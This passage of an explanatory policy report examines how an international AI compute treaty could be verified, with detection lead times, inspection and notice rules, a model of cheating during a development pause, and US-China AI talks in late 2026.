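| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For the smaller clusters, the values in the last two columns are close, so an owner who started training on the first day could cross the limit soon after discovery. That would not necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the size of the runs behind near-leading models in August 2025, to leave a safety margin. At the speed they assume, 1,000 chips would take almost ten years to complete the much larger run in the earlier examples.

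Finding every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement is very ambitious, because intelligence agencies would need to have mapped them beforehand. Public researchers have so far located less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably track sites of that size, but they cite no test of this.

NIPP (2026), a defense policy institute, objects more fundamentally to treaties of this kind. It considers AI a general-purpose technology, unlike a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and thinks the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This draft relies mainly on counting chips, so the objection is weaker there, but it is stronger after the count because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next.

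### Shortening the steps after notice

The draft does not require notice of construction, so an owner who complied with it could convert a factory in four months and not have to tell the coalition until two weeks before the chips arrived. Scher and colleagues also outline earlier, looser stages of cooperation, one with a confidential yearly exchange of data center locations and capacities. If a four-month retrofit began just after one exchange, a three-month training run there could end five months before the next.

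A duty to report every large site before work begins would close that gap for honest owners. Cheats would not comply, but observers who found an unreported site would only have to prove that it was a large data center, not what it was computing. However, companies would have to reveal their expansion plans, and governments would give their rivals a list of targets. A minimum waiting period would also cost owners money if it left finished buildings empty.

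Standing inspection rights would be most useful at known data centers, where a forbidden training run may produce no outward sign. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are for research into more capable AI. Both sides would worry about their secrets, and Arnold warns that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its technology. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data from a training facility and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect the code and report only whether the owner had complied, but they call this speculative.

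Governments could save even more time by agreeing on responses beforehand. Under the draft, members would agree not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, which would mean consenting in advance that another country may bomb a data center on their soil. Few governments would accept that easily, and bombing on a false alarm could kill people. Switching the computers off first would do much less harm, because the owner loses computing time but can switch them back on if the suspicion was wrong. The draft already requires this at declared sites when inspectors can't get enough assurance about how the owner is using the chips.

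The table adds these measures to the earlier example of observers who need eight months. It assumes that quick inspections cut interpretation from two months to half a month, which is about twice the draft's time limits, and that an agreed response takes one month instead of five. The one-month figure is only an illustration. Each training run lasts three months, and all figures are in months.

| | Time observers need | Margin, four-month retrofit | Margin, two-year campus | Margin, existing site |
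| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preparation | 8 | −1 | 19 | −5 |
| Quick inspections | 6.5 | 0.5 | 20.5 | −3.5 |
| Quick inspections and an agreed response | 2.5 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

With both measures, observers could take five and a half months to notice the retrofit and still finish in time. At an existing site, they need both measures and must also notice the forbidden run within a month and a half, which probably requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building.

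These gains depend on the owner's government letting inspectors in. If it refuses, other governments quickly learn that something is wrong, but they again have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and force.

### Responding by restarting

Governments that have paused their own AI programs can also respond by restarting them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to detect this and restart before the follower catches up. The deadline therefore depends on the leader's head start, and the leader doesn't have to find or destroy any particular building.

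That deadline gets shorter during the pause. In the model, both countries keep adding computers, with capacity doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster:

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months |

Observers who need eight months would have four months to spare at first but would be too late from about month 14. Faster data center construction worsens this problem by helping both countries add computers. A cap on new computers would help, and the draft treaty lets its council limit chip production for a similar reason.

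Gan also asks when both countries would find an agreement worth keeping. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating but cheap enough for both to accept. In the main example, both conditions hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures assume that the leader can restart instantly. If restarting took two months, the 18.9 months would fall to roughly 11.

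Deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than reliably catching it. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The claim that the deadline shrinks is more convincing than any particular date, because it follows from letting computing power grow during a pause.

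### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during President Xi's state visit, to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions data centers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

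The incident channel could shorten the interpretation step, because a government worried about a site could ask about it the same day. But the announcements set no deadline for a reply and give no right to inspect.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

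Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six American companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, have separately promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The reported terms of these promises, and of the talks with China, don't require anyone to give notice of a new data center. An auditor might hear about one early, but has no reported duty to tell another government.
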